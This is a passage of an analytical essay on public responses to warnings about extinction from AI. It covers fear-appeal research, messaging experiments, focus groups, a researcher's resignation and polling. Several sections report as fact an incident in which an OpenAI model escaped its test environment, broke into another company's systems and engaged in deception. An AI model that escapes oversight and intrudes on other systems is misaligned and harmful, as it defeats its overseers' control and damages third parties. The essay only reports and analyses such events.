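Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and at some point surpass us. His argument doesn't require a more precise idea of intelligence. He adds that AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and that researchers have found a similar general ability in rats and primates. He also pokes fun at Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple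 sums, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. A recent OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

Alexander clearly has the better argument on whether AI would keep improving. Pinker's point about observation is stronger, because a mathematician can settle a question about fluids by reasoning alone, but an AI that wanted to design a new disease would presumably have to test it. Testing might slow a hostile superintelligence down and give people a chance to notice, but it wouldn't make the superintelligence safe.

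They also disagree about the probability of extinction. Pinker cites Alexander's estimates that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity, and notes that this is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) awarded him a point for that phrase. He is right that the estimates look more precise than they are, since nobody can check them against past extinctions. But "preposterous" also implies a very low probability, and no better data supports it.

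Robbins, writing as Ayn Rand, underrated the disagreement between the two men. Both say that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, so Robbins thought they differed only over what kind of machine it is. But someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in four has reason to accept expensive regulation that delays new medicines. Someone who finds the idea of extinction preposterous will want rules against fraud, accidents and misuse, but will see little point in slowing AI down.

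## Does fear persuade people or put them off?

Pinker and Alexander argued about whether people should fear superintelligent AI. Whether frightening people leads them to do anything useful is a separate question. Psychologists have been testing versions of it since the 1950s, mostly with health warnings. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Examples include the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet.

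### When fear should work

Some early researchers thought that a moderate amount of fear would motivate people, but that too much would make them stop listening or disparage the message. Most later theories put less weight on the amount of fear and more on efficacy, which is the audience's belief that a proposed response would work and that they can carry it out. People can believe the first without the second, as when a smoker is sure that quitting prevents cancer but also sure that she will never manage to quit.

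In the extended parallel process model, the best-known of these theories, people judge a warning in two steps. They first consider whether the threat is serious and could affect them, and ignore the message if not. If they feel threatened, they then consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think so, they deal with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise they deal with their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, minimize the threat or reject the message, according to the summary of the model in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*.

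Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) was for years the main evidence for this view. They concluded that strong fear appeals persuade more than weak ones, and that behavior changes most when a strong fear appeal comes with a strong message that people can act effectively against the threat. They also found that fear appeals provoke some defensive avoidance.

If the theory is right, it is hard to warn people about superintelligence effectively. A warning about tetanus comes with a vaccine that works and takes a few minutes, but the proposed response to superintelligence is usually a law or a treaty. A frightened listener has to believe both that it would control the technology and that people like them could help bring it about. Yudkowsky's announcement that humanity obviously would not solve the alignment problem gave readers little reason to believe either, and the theory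 predicts that many people who hear such a message will change the subject.

### Sixty years of experiments

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder message or none. People in the first group ended up closer to what the message recommended, by a modest average of 0.29 standard deviations across attitudes, intentions and behavior. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who received the frightening message would be closer to the recommendation about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

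As the theory predicts, messages that assured people they could act, or that acting would help, had about twice the effect of messages without such assurance (0.43 against 0.21). The effect without assurance was small but clearly above zero, which contradicts the strong form of the theory, in which frightening people without assurance backfires. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

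Researchers compared at least three levels of fear in 21 samples, and the most frightening message worked about as well as the moderate one. The estimated difference was −0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could still help or harm somewhat. Speakers probably gain little by frightening an audience that is already worried.

Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that reminders of death make people dismiss warnings about extinction. The meta-analysis gives this only weak support. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that used the word "death" had a smaller average effect than messages that did not (0.16 against 0.34), but the margins of error overlap, and the gap didn't persist at longer delays. Messages that mentioned death and also asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a suntan or daring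 driving, had a slightly negative average effect (−0.11). With only 18 samples, the true effect could easily be zero. If it is real, it matters more for AI developers than for the general public, because for developers, heeding the warnings would mean stopping work they are proud of.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined which kind of assurance helps, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Most of the comparisons came from the 2015 collection, which Albarracín helped compile, so the paper is a closer look at much of the same evidence, not an independent check. Fear appeals had a larger effect when they said that the recommended action works (0.35 with the statement, 0.18 without). Telling people that they could manage the action made no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). The second result is shaky because only one of the experiments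 varied the two kinds of assurance separately. If it holds, it is more important for someone warning about AI to explain why a treaty would work than to explain how easy it is to call a senator.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to AI. About 80 percent of the messages in the 2022 analysis were about health, and the participants were mostly women and often students. For the 11 comparisons about the environment, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for environmental and social topics, but with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45. The risk from superintelligence is more like climate change than gum disease, because no individual can prevent it alone. Frightening messages about AI therefore probably have a smaller effect than the average for health messages.

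Most of the experiments also measured what people thought or intended. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one article measured whether people got vaccinated. In that experiment, people saw a flipchart with or without frightening material about tetanus, and about the same number in each group got vaccinated.

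### Gloom about the climate

The best large test of alarming messages about a problem nobody can solve alone comes from climate research. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise presented "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change.

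The researchers then measured participants' belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy. They also offered participants the tedious task of searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page a participant finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

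The gloomy messages increased willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than any other exercise. But people who saw them completed fewer pages of the tree task than the control group. The messages also reduced support for climate policies among people who had doubted climate change or been unsure about it.

Gloom may have made planting a few trees seem pointless, as a theory based on efficacy would predict. But the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent, five of the other exercises appeared to increase planting, although some of the negative effects remained.

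Policy support rose most when participants wrote a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. The increase was only 2.6 percent, but the exercise worked on almost everyone except the firmest skeptics. Writing the letter makes people think about a future threat and their own efforts at the same time, which is closer to the determination Bostrom recommended in 2014 than to alarm or reassurance.

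In a linked experiment, behavioral scientists and members of the public tried to predict the American results, and neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. This is a reason to be cautious about confident predictions of how the public will respond to alarm about AI.

### Fear and hope about AI

The AI study that comes closest to comparing tones is an Oxford master's dissertation, which its author, Johanna, summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum. It dates from when the Future of Life Institute's proposed six-month pause was still under discussion, so it shows how people reacted to warnings when AI was much weaker and less familiar.

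The study had 1,200 American participants, divided at random into four groups. One was a control group, and the other three each read an article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article dealt only with these risks, the hope article emphasized promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

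The fear article raised the perceived risk of extinction most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of those who read the fear article rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". The fear article might have had a larger effect if readers had not found it less credible.

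Participants also said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support. The hope article had the highest average, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. An automatically generated summary under the post includes the claim that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation", but the data don't establish this.

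Readers of the hope article were more likely to think that regulation would be effective, and Johanna attributes the article's slight lead partly to this belief. But readers who felt more afraid also tended to support regulation more. Both findings fit the older research on health, in which the most persuasive messages describe a threat together with a response that works.

The fear article, however, raised support for a six-month pause the most, and people who felt hopeful after reading were less likely to support one. Someone who learns that capable people are already reducing the risk may welcome an agency to help them, but has less reason to want everyone to stop. A hopeful message could therefore help a campaign for safety standards but hurt one for a halt. This gives MIRI, which wants a halt, a practical reason to avoid reassuring people, in addition to its belief that reassurance would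 be dishonest.

The fear and hope articles each slightly increased people's intention to read about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. Any strong emotion seemed to help. A communicator who only wants people to keep paying attention may not need to choose between fear and hope.

Johanna admits, "I tested too many things without robust hypotheses", so some of the results may be due to chance. The finding that fear raises perceived risk is the most reliable, because it appeared on all the measures of existential risk. The explanations involving hope, credibility and efficacy are less secure, because Johanna could randomly assign the articles but not the feelings they produced. People who become frightened by an article may already differ from those who don't.

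### Asking the same people twice

Other researchers have asked people about AI, given them a warning and asked again. Such studies are cheap to run, but without a control group it's hard to tell how much of the change comes from the warning. People may change their answers because they have thought about the question for longer, or because they can guess what the researcher hopes to find.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly found that humanlike descriptions of AI made little difference to readers' views. The researchers recruited Americans in early 2026. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons and said the clock was ticking. The researchers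 analyzed answers from the 97 people who passed a reading test.

These readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, was about 37 for safety testing. A large Bayes factor means there was almost certainly some change, but the change could be small.

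The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's views about humans losing control of AI, the question most closely related to extinction. The packet seems to have had little or no effect on whether people thought AI would replace human workers, or on how much they blamed users and developers for harm. A frightening text about AI apparently doesn't make people more pessimistic about every aspect of it.

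The result on safety testing is less certain than the Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the second set may have produced gloomier answers regardless of the reading. Another 718 people answered the same surveys after reading neutral articles, but the researchers did not compare them with the Doomsday readers.

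If the loss of confidence in testing is real, it could be awkward for campaigners, because safety testing is one of the main responses that governments and companies propose. A warning that makes people doubt testing may push them towards a stronger measure, such as a halt, or persuade them that nothing will work, but the study did not measure which of these happens.

The earliest of these studies, from 2023, is by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks. The 500 American and Dutch participants were in ten groups of 50, and each group read a news article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

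Georgiadis also reported that an average of 40 percent of participants became more aware of the risk, ranging from 26 to 64 percent across individual articles and videos. Participants counted as more aware if they moved AI up their list of possible causes of human extinction or added it to the list. Those who moved AI down were not subtracted from the total, so some of the 40 percent may be people whose answers shifted at random. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this problem, but it was still measured without a control group.

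### What counterarguments do

People who read a campaigner's warning also hear counterarguments in public life. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one short argument, and estimated it again. In the first round, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Afterwards 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged, although many of them said they found the argument for worrying fairly compelling.

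In the main round of 500 people, the pollsters left out the counterarguments. Twenty percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the counterarguments caused the difference between rounds, a warning that works on its own could fail in a debate. But the pollsters did not assign people to the rounds at random. The rise in the main round is also weak evidence. If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one poll in 15.

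The pollsters also included a fake argument that presented AI's possible contribution to music production as a threat to humanity. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. People may therefore mean very little when they call an argument compelling. This should make us more cautious about any study that relies on such ratings, including Trippenbach and colleagues' test, in which people ranked messages.

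People at the Harvard book talk in March 2026 also heard counterarguments, but overall they became more worried. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of existential risk and 6 lowered it.

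The rise in the median from 50 to 70 percent overstates how persuasive the event was, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average estimate rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

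Counterarguments may reassure people less when someone answers them. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested testing this by adding a reply under each counterargument. But a Harvard audience that chose to attend a talk about everyone dying is hard to compare with an online panel. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Soares co-wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which measured his own effect as the speaker.

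The designs differ so much that the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable:

| Study | People | Control group | What it measured | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | Yes | Perceived risk, support for regulation and a pause, intentions to engage | Right after reading |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 American readers of the Doomsday packet | None used for this packet | Views on AI's impact, testing, control, work and responsibility | Right after reading |
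| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch | No | Estimated chance of extinction, ranking of causes | Right after reading or watching |
| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans in four rounds | Only the fake argument about music | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | Right after reading |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people at a talk | No | Estimated risk, confidence, priority | The same evening |
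| Vlasceanu and colleagues (climate) | 59,440 people in 63 countries | Yes | Belief, policy support, sharing, work on a task | Right after the exercise |

### Tone or content?

None of the AI studies isolates tone. In the Oxford study, the fear article described dangers, while the hope article also described what people were doing about them, so the articles differed in facts as well as emotion. If the hope article made regulation seem more effective, the reason may be its hopeful tone or its information about solutions, which a grim article could also have included.

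Experiments that compare articles about AI's benefits with articles about its risks have the same problem to a greater degree, because the two kinds of article have different subjects. They can show whether it matters if people read about the benefits or the risks, but not whether warnings about the risks should sound alarmed or calm. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk also differed from their other headlines in subject.

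Using only one article for each tone causes a further difficulty, which a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory raised under the Oxford post. Perhaps the fear article was just better written, or had a more memorable example. A larger sample of readers would not help. Suppose that individual answers have a standard deviation of *s*, and that articles written in the same tone differ in their average effect by a standard deviation of *a*. With *n* readers and *m* articles for each tone, the standard error of the difference between two tones is

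√(2*s*²/*n* + 2*a*²/*m*).

If *s* is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale and *a* is 0.2, a study with one article and 300 readers per tone, roughly the Oxford design, has a standard error of 0.31 points. Ten times as many readers would reduce it only to 0.29. Keeping 300 readers per tone but dividing them among ten articles would reduce it to 0.15. The real values of *s* and *a* are unknown, but unless articles in the same tone are nearly interchangeable, researchers studying tone would gain more from adding articles than from adding readers.

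A better experiment would vary fear and efficacy separately. Every article would give the same facts about the danger. Half would use an alarmed tone and half a calm one, and half of each group would also explain why a particular policy could work. Researchers could then see whether alarm helps only when people also read about a remedy, as the theory predicts, and whether a calm article with a remedy works just as well.

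### From answers to actions

Telling a researcher that you support an AI agency takes little effort. Attending a meeting or changing your vote takes more, and the climate study suggests that a message can increase easy actions while reducing harder ones. In the Oxford study, participants said whether they intended to discuss AI risk within six months, but the summary reports no follow-up on whether they did. Social Change Lab's British trial offered people a real petition to sign, but it compared messages on different subjects, such as jobs and extinction, rather than messages in different tones.

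The effects of warnings about AI may also fade. All five AI studies in the table measured effects within minutes or hours. Georgiadis's summary refers to earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, and in the 2015 meta-analysis the average effect was still positive in the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later. But a warning about superintelligence may fade faster than one about smoking, because people may hear nothing more about the subject for weeks, or may hear a confident rebuttal the next day. Someone warned about smoking sees cigarettes every day and can act on the warning at any time.

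Fear seems to make people think the risk from AI is greater. The Oxford experiment, which had a control group, supports this, as do most of the before-and-after studies. Fear may also increase support for a pause, though the evidence is a single article. The main argument for hope is that it makes a remedy seem effective, but a writer can describe an effective remedy without sounding cheerful. The prediction that frightened people will turn away has not held up well as a general rule, but it could still be true of people who already doubt the danger, or of tasks that demand real effort.

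None of these studies measured whether changing only the tone of a warning leads people to do more about AI a month later. They also didn't compare a determined tone with a resigned one. Researchers could easily do so by showing a few thousand people the three versions of Hubinger's estimate at the start of this subject, since all three give the same facts.

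## Who and what makes the warnings believable to the public

People judge a warning that AI could kill everyone partly by its tone. They may also consider who is speaking, whether anything similar has already happened, and how the speaker describes the technology. In the summer of 2026, a consultancy called Engagious was testing warnings about AI when events gave it a reason to replace the speakers with a story.

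### Three chief executives and one incident

Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The results are in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't, even though Musk had helped pay for Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. Before the August round, more details emerged about how an OpenAI model had left its test environment and broken into another company's systems, so the writers replaced the three executives with a simple account of the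 incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

An appeal to authority works only on people who trust the authority. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 45 percent of Americans do not trust the leaders of AI companies at all, another 29 percent trust them "not so much", and only 3 percent trust them a lot. People who distrust Altman can still judge for themselves whether a break-in by an AI is alarming.

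But distrust doesn't always weaken a warning. Some people presumably distrust AI executives because they think the executives are reckless, and would easily believe that their products are dangerous. The poll measured trust in general, so it doesn't show whether people believe executives who warn against their own products.

Engagious recommends presenting the case in this order:

1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
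2. The OpenAI incident, as an example of an emerging problem.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, or AI threatens humanity by itself.
4. Specific government measures, including federal safety tests, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on chips.

Trippenbach and colleagues also wanted campaigners to start with present harms, but Engagious goes on to the catastrophic risks in the same conversation. A listener who hears the whole script will know what the speaker is worried about, so this approach largely avoids recruiting people under false pretenses.

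Engagious expected this order to work before it began its research, and it reports no comparison with any other order. Its July groups also supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so a campaigner who wants only those policies may not need to persuade anyone about extinction. The finding is less useful to someone who wants a halt, because none of the six policies would stop AI development.

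Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". Some of the men worried that nothing would restrain China, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials could enforce them. The argument that AI makes people dumber was unpersuasive because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. A rival script promising enormous gains in health, food and wealth also did badly.

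This is weak evidence for a general rule. Focus groups are small, and Engagious is summarizing its own work without giving the number of participants or their dial scores. Besides adding the incident and removing the executives between rounds, the writers replaced the argument about AI making people dumber with one about dehumanization and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Participants responded to that admission by bringing up *Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek*, and perhaps it disarmed some skeptics. To learn whether replacing the executives with the incident made the difference, Engagious would have had to give some groups the incident and others the executives, and keep the rest of the script the same.

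### Whether humanlike language matters

The script's outline describes the model as "escaping" and "engaging in deception", which are things people do. Critics say such language makes AI seem more capable, or more like a person, than it is. If they are right, these verbs could account for some of the effect of a story like this.

Hou and colleagues tested whether humanlike wording changes what people think. They analyzed answers from 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages of neutral articles. The articles were about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. They edited each set of articles into two versions. In the humanlike version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

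They compared how much readers of each version changed their answers on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control, and whether AI is good for society. For both technologies combined, the data favored little or no difference on 12 of the measures and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will equal human teachers.

The frightening "Doomsday" packet did change some views, so Hou and colleagues suggest that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its language. That is plausible, but humanlike wording is only one part of style. The neutral articles were all fairly calm, so the experiment doesn't show whether an alarmed article persuades more people than a calm one. It also measured only the effect of a single sitting, and years of headlines about what AI "wants" might have a larger effect. For now, a writer who describes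 the OpenAI incident in drier language probably loses very little persuasiveness.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Less than three weeks after the last Engagious group, Jacob Coxon joined those warning the public about AI. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On the evening of 8 September, he announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. ChatGPT Is Eating the World *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) quotes his warning that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

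Coxon's argument was more careful than those lines suggest. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, not fake. He said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also named a possible remedy, "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

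The estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade came from Evan Hubinger's reply, not from Coxon. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* makes the two easy to confuse by putting Hubinger's figure and Coxon's "gambling with our lives" in a single headline.

The post had 86 million views by the next morning, according to Harding's report for the conservative *Daily Wire*, *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. By 13 September it had 169 million views and 790,000 likes, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). By comparison, Jan Leike's May 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI over safety drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Views count how often a post appears on a screen, so this one reached fewer than 169 million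 people, and many of them will have scrolled past.

### Why this warning spread

Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, quotes a colleague who thought OpenAI's escaped agents had given people a tangible example of AI going rogue, and that worries about data centers and jobs had made them more willing to listen. Coxon also began a media tour the day he posted, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

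*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) emphasizes the response to Coxon. Hubinger backed him in public, and another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Paddo thinks the replies explain nearly everything, because people inside the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations. A few days later, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

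Confirmation by colleagues probably helped the post spread. Hubinger replied within hours, early enough to affect its reach, and readers no longer had to rely on one stranger's word. But popular posts also attract more replies, so the post's popularity must account for some of the confirmation.

The incident can't be the whole explanation either, because *Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after the news of the escape and nothing similar followed. One difference is that the letter was cautious and collective, whereas Coxon was one person who had given up his job and said everyone might die. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it, about safety taking "a backseat to shiny products", is a complaint about a company's priorities. Soares could reasonably count Coxon's success as evidence for blunt speech, but it is one case, and nobody knows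 what would have happened if Coxon had posted the same words in May 2024.

His post also drew a complaint from Forlini (2026), who wrote in *Fortune* that it unsettled people without telling them what to do. Governments and companies would have to arrange a temporary ban, and research on fear appeals suggests that a frightened audience needs to hear how a remedy would work.

### Six weeks on the job

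Critics soon pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic only briefly. He joined from OpenAI in July 2026, according to a *Daily Caller* report that paddo cites, so he had been there for about six to ten weeks. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon had reached "such a definitive conclusion" after only six weeks there. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) also mentions the six weeks, and argues more broadly that the industry uses doom as hype. Tenbarge says such warnings terrorize the public, and describes receiving many messages from anxious readers.

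Coxon had written that he spent three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic". That was his combined time at the two companies, but the wording could suggest a longer stay at Anthropic than he had. Some press coverage strengthened that impression. Fortune reported in the headline of *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that he quit in alarm at what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab".

His short stay makes him a weaker witness about Anthropic's culture. It matters less for his claims about what AI researchers believe, because he had been among them for three years and people who had worked at Anthropic longer confirmed what he said. He worked on making models more capable rather than safer, so his opinion about whether anyone can control a superintelligence is worth less than Hubinger's.

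Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, objects that Coxon feared AI long before he joined either company and belonged to an organized movement that planned the publicity, though Goertzel accepts that the fear seems "heartfelt". There was clearly some planning, since the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, which paddo describes as an ordinary press embargo.

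If Goertzel is right, Coxon would have been alarmed whatever his work showed him, so his resignation is weaker evidence that what goes on inside the labs is alarming than a neutral engineer's would be. But that doesn't make him insincere. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his stock options. People rarely give up that much to say something they don't believe, though he could still be wrong.

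### What the polls asked

Headlines after Coxon's resignation suggested that the public had been won over. On 16 September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a *Politico* poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. But people can accept that something could happen without being terrified of it or changing what they do.

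The wording of poll questions makes a similar difference. When Quinnipiac asked about concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published by the polling firm YouGov in September 2026, reports that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27 percent of voters said extinction was likely.

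| Poll | Date | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | September 2026 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
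| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | The voter's two most important issues | 6% included AI |

The polls also differ in their dates and samples, so wording doesn't account for all of the gap between 73 and 27 percent. But one would expect more people to agree that something could threaten us than that it will probably kill us.

Questions about concern are also ambiguous. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent can be very concerned because the stakes are high, and someone who thinks extinction is likely in 300 years may not be concerned at all. It is also unclear which threat people have in mind. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing it on their own. Some of the 73 percent may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or dictators.

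People may not form a consistent view of AI before they answer a poll. Android Central (2025) covered an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll under the headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". If more than half expected the first and 61 percent the second, at least a tenth of the sample must have expected both. The two beliefs are compatible, because an AI less intelligent than humans could still help someone make a plague, but Yudkowsky is warning about AI that surpasses human intelligence.

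### Before and after September

To find out whether the warnings changed opinion, we need surveys that ask the same question at different times. Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on AI is rare.

YouGov's recurring question about AI ending the human race is the best available series. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The figure fell to 43 percent that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36 percent in late 2024 (MarketingProfs), so concern seems to have declined for a year and a half after the open letters of 2023. It rose again during 2025, according to YouGov, well before any AI agents had escaped.

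Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were worried rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. These figures cover three years, so they don't show what effect Coxon's posts had. But they fit the July focus groups, in which AI executives' statements didn't sway conservatives. Liberals may also have become more suspicious of AI as the Trump administration embraced it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide in a poll of 18 to 21 September, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

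When Quinnipiac repeated a different question in September, 53 percent of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The escaped agents, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown all came between the two polls. Perhaps these events made people more afraid of extinction without affecting their view of AI in daily life, or perhaps they mostly added to the fears of people who were already worried. Quinnipiac's question about human survival can't settle this because it has no comparable result from before the summer.

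A better comparison may come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). Both surveys predate Coxon's posts, so another one would show what has changed since.

### Support for slowing down

Americans agree much more about what to do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent preferred to slow it down and 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

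The typical American is therefore closer to Amodei's position than to Yudkowsky's. Still, three in ten is a lot of support for a stop, given that almost no national politician had proposed one a year earlier. Some of those people might withdraw their support if the stop lasted for decades, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because the poll's wording suggests a wait for a safety inspection.

### Why worried people rank AI low

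In the poll that Jain describes, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than voters overall to rank AI among their top two issues. In total, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, but 25 percent thought so and did not rank AI in their top two. That leaves about 2 percent who both expected extinction and gave AI priority. They made up roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, while 6 percent of all voters gave AI priority.

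There are ordinary reasons why people might call extinction from AI likely but not name AI as a top issue, absurd as that looks. Telling a pollster that extinction is likely takes no effort, whereas naming AI as a top issue means leaving out something else, such as the cost of living. Voters may also think extinction is distant, or that no election will affect it. If both candidates say the same thing about AI, or nothing, it makes sense to vote on another issue. Some people who call extinction likely may not believe it the way they believe their rent is due.

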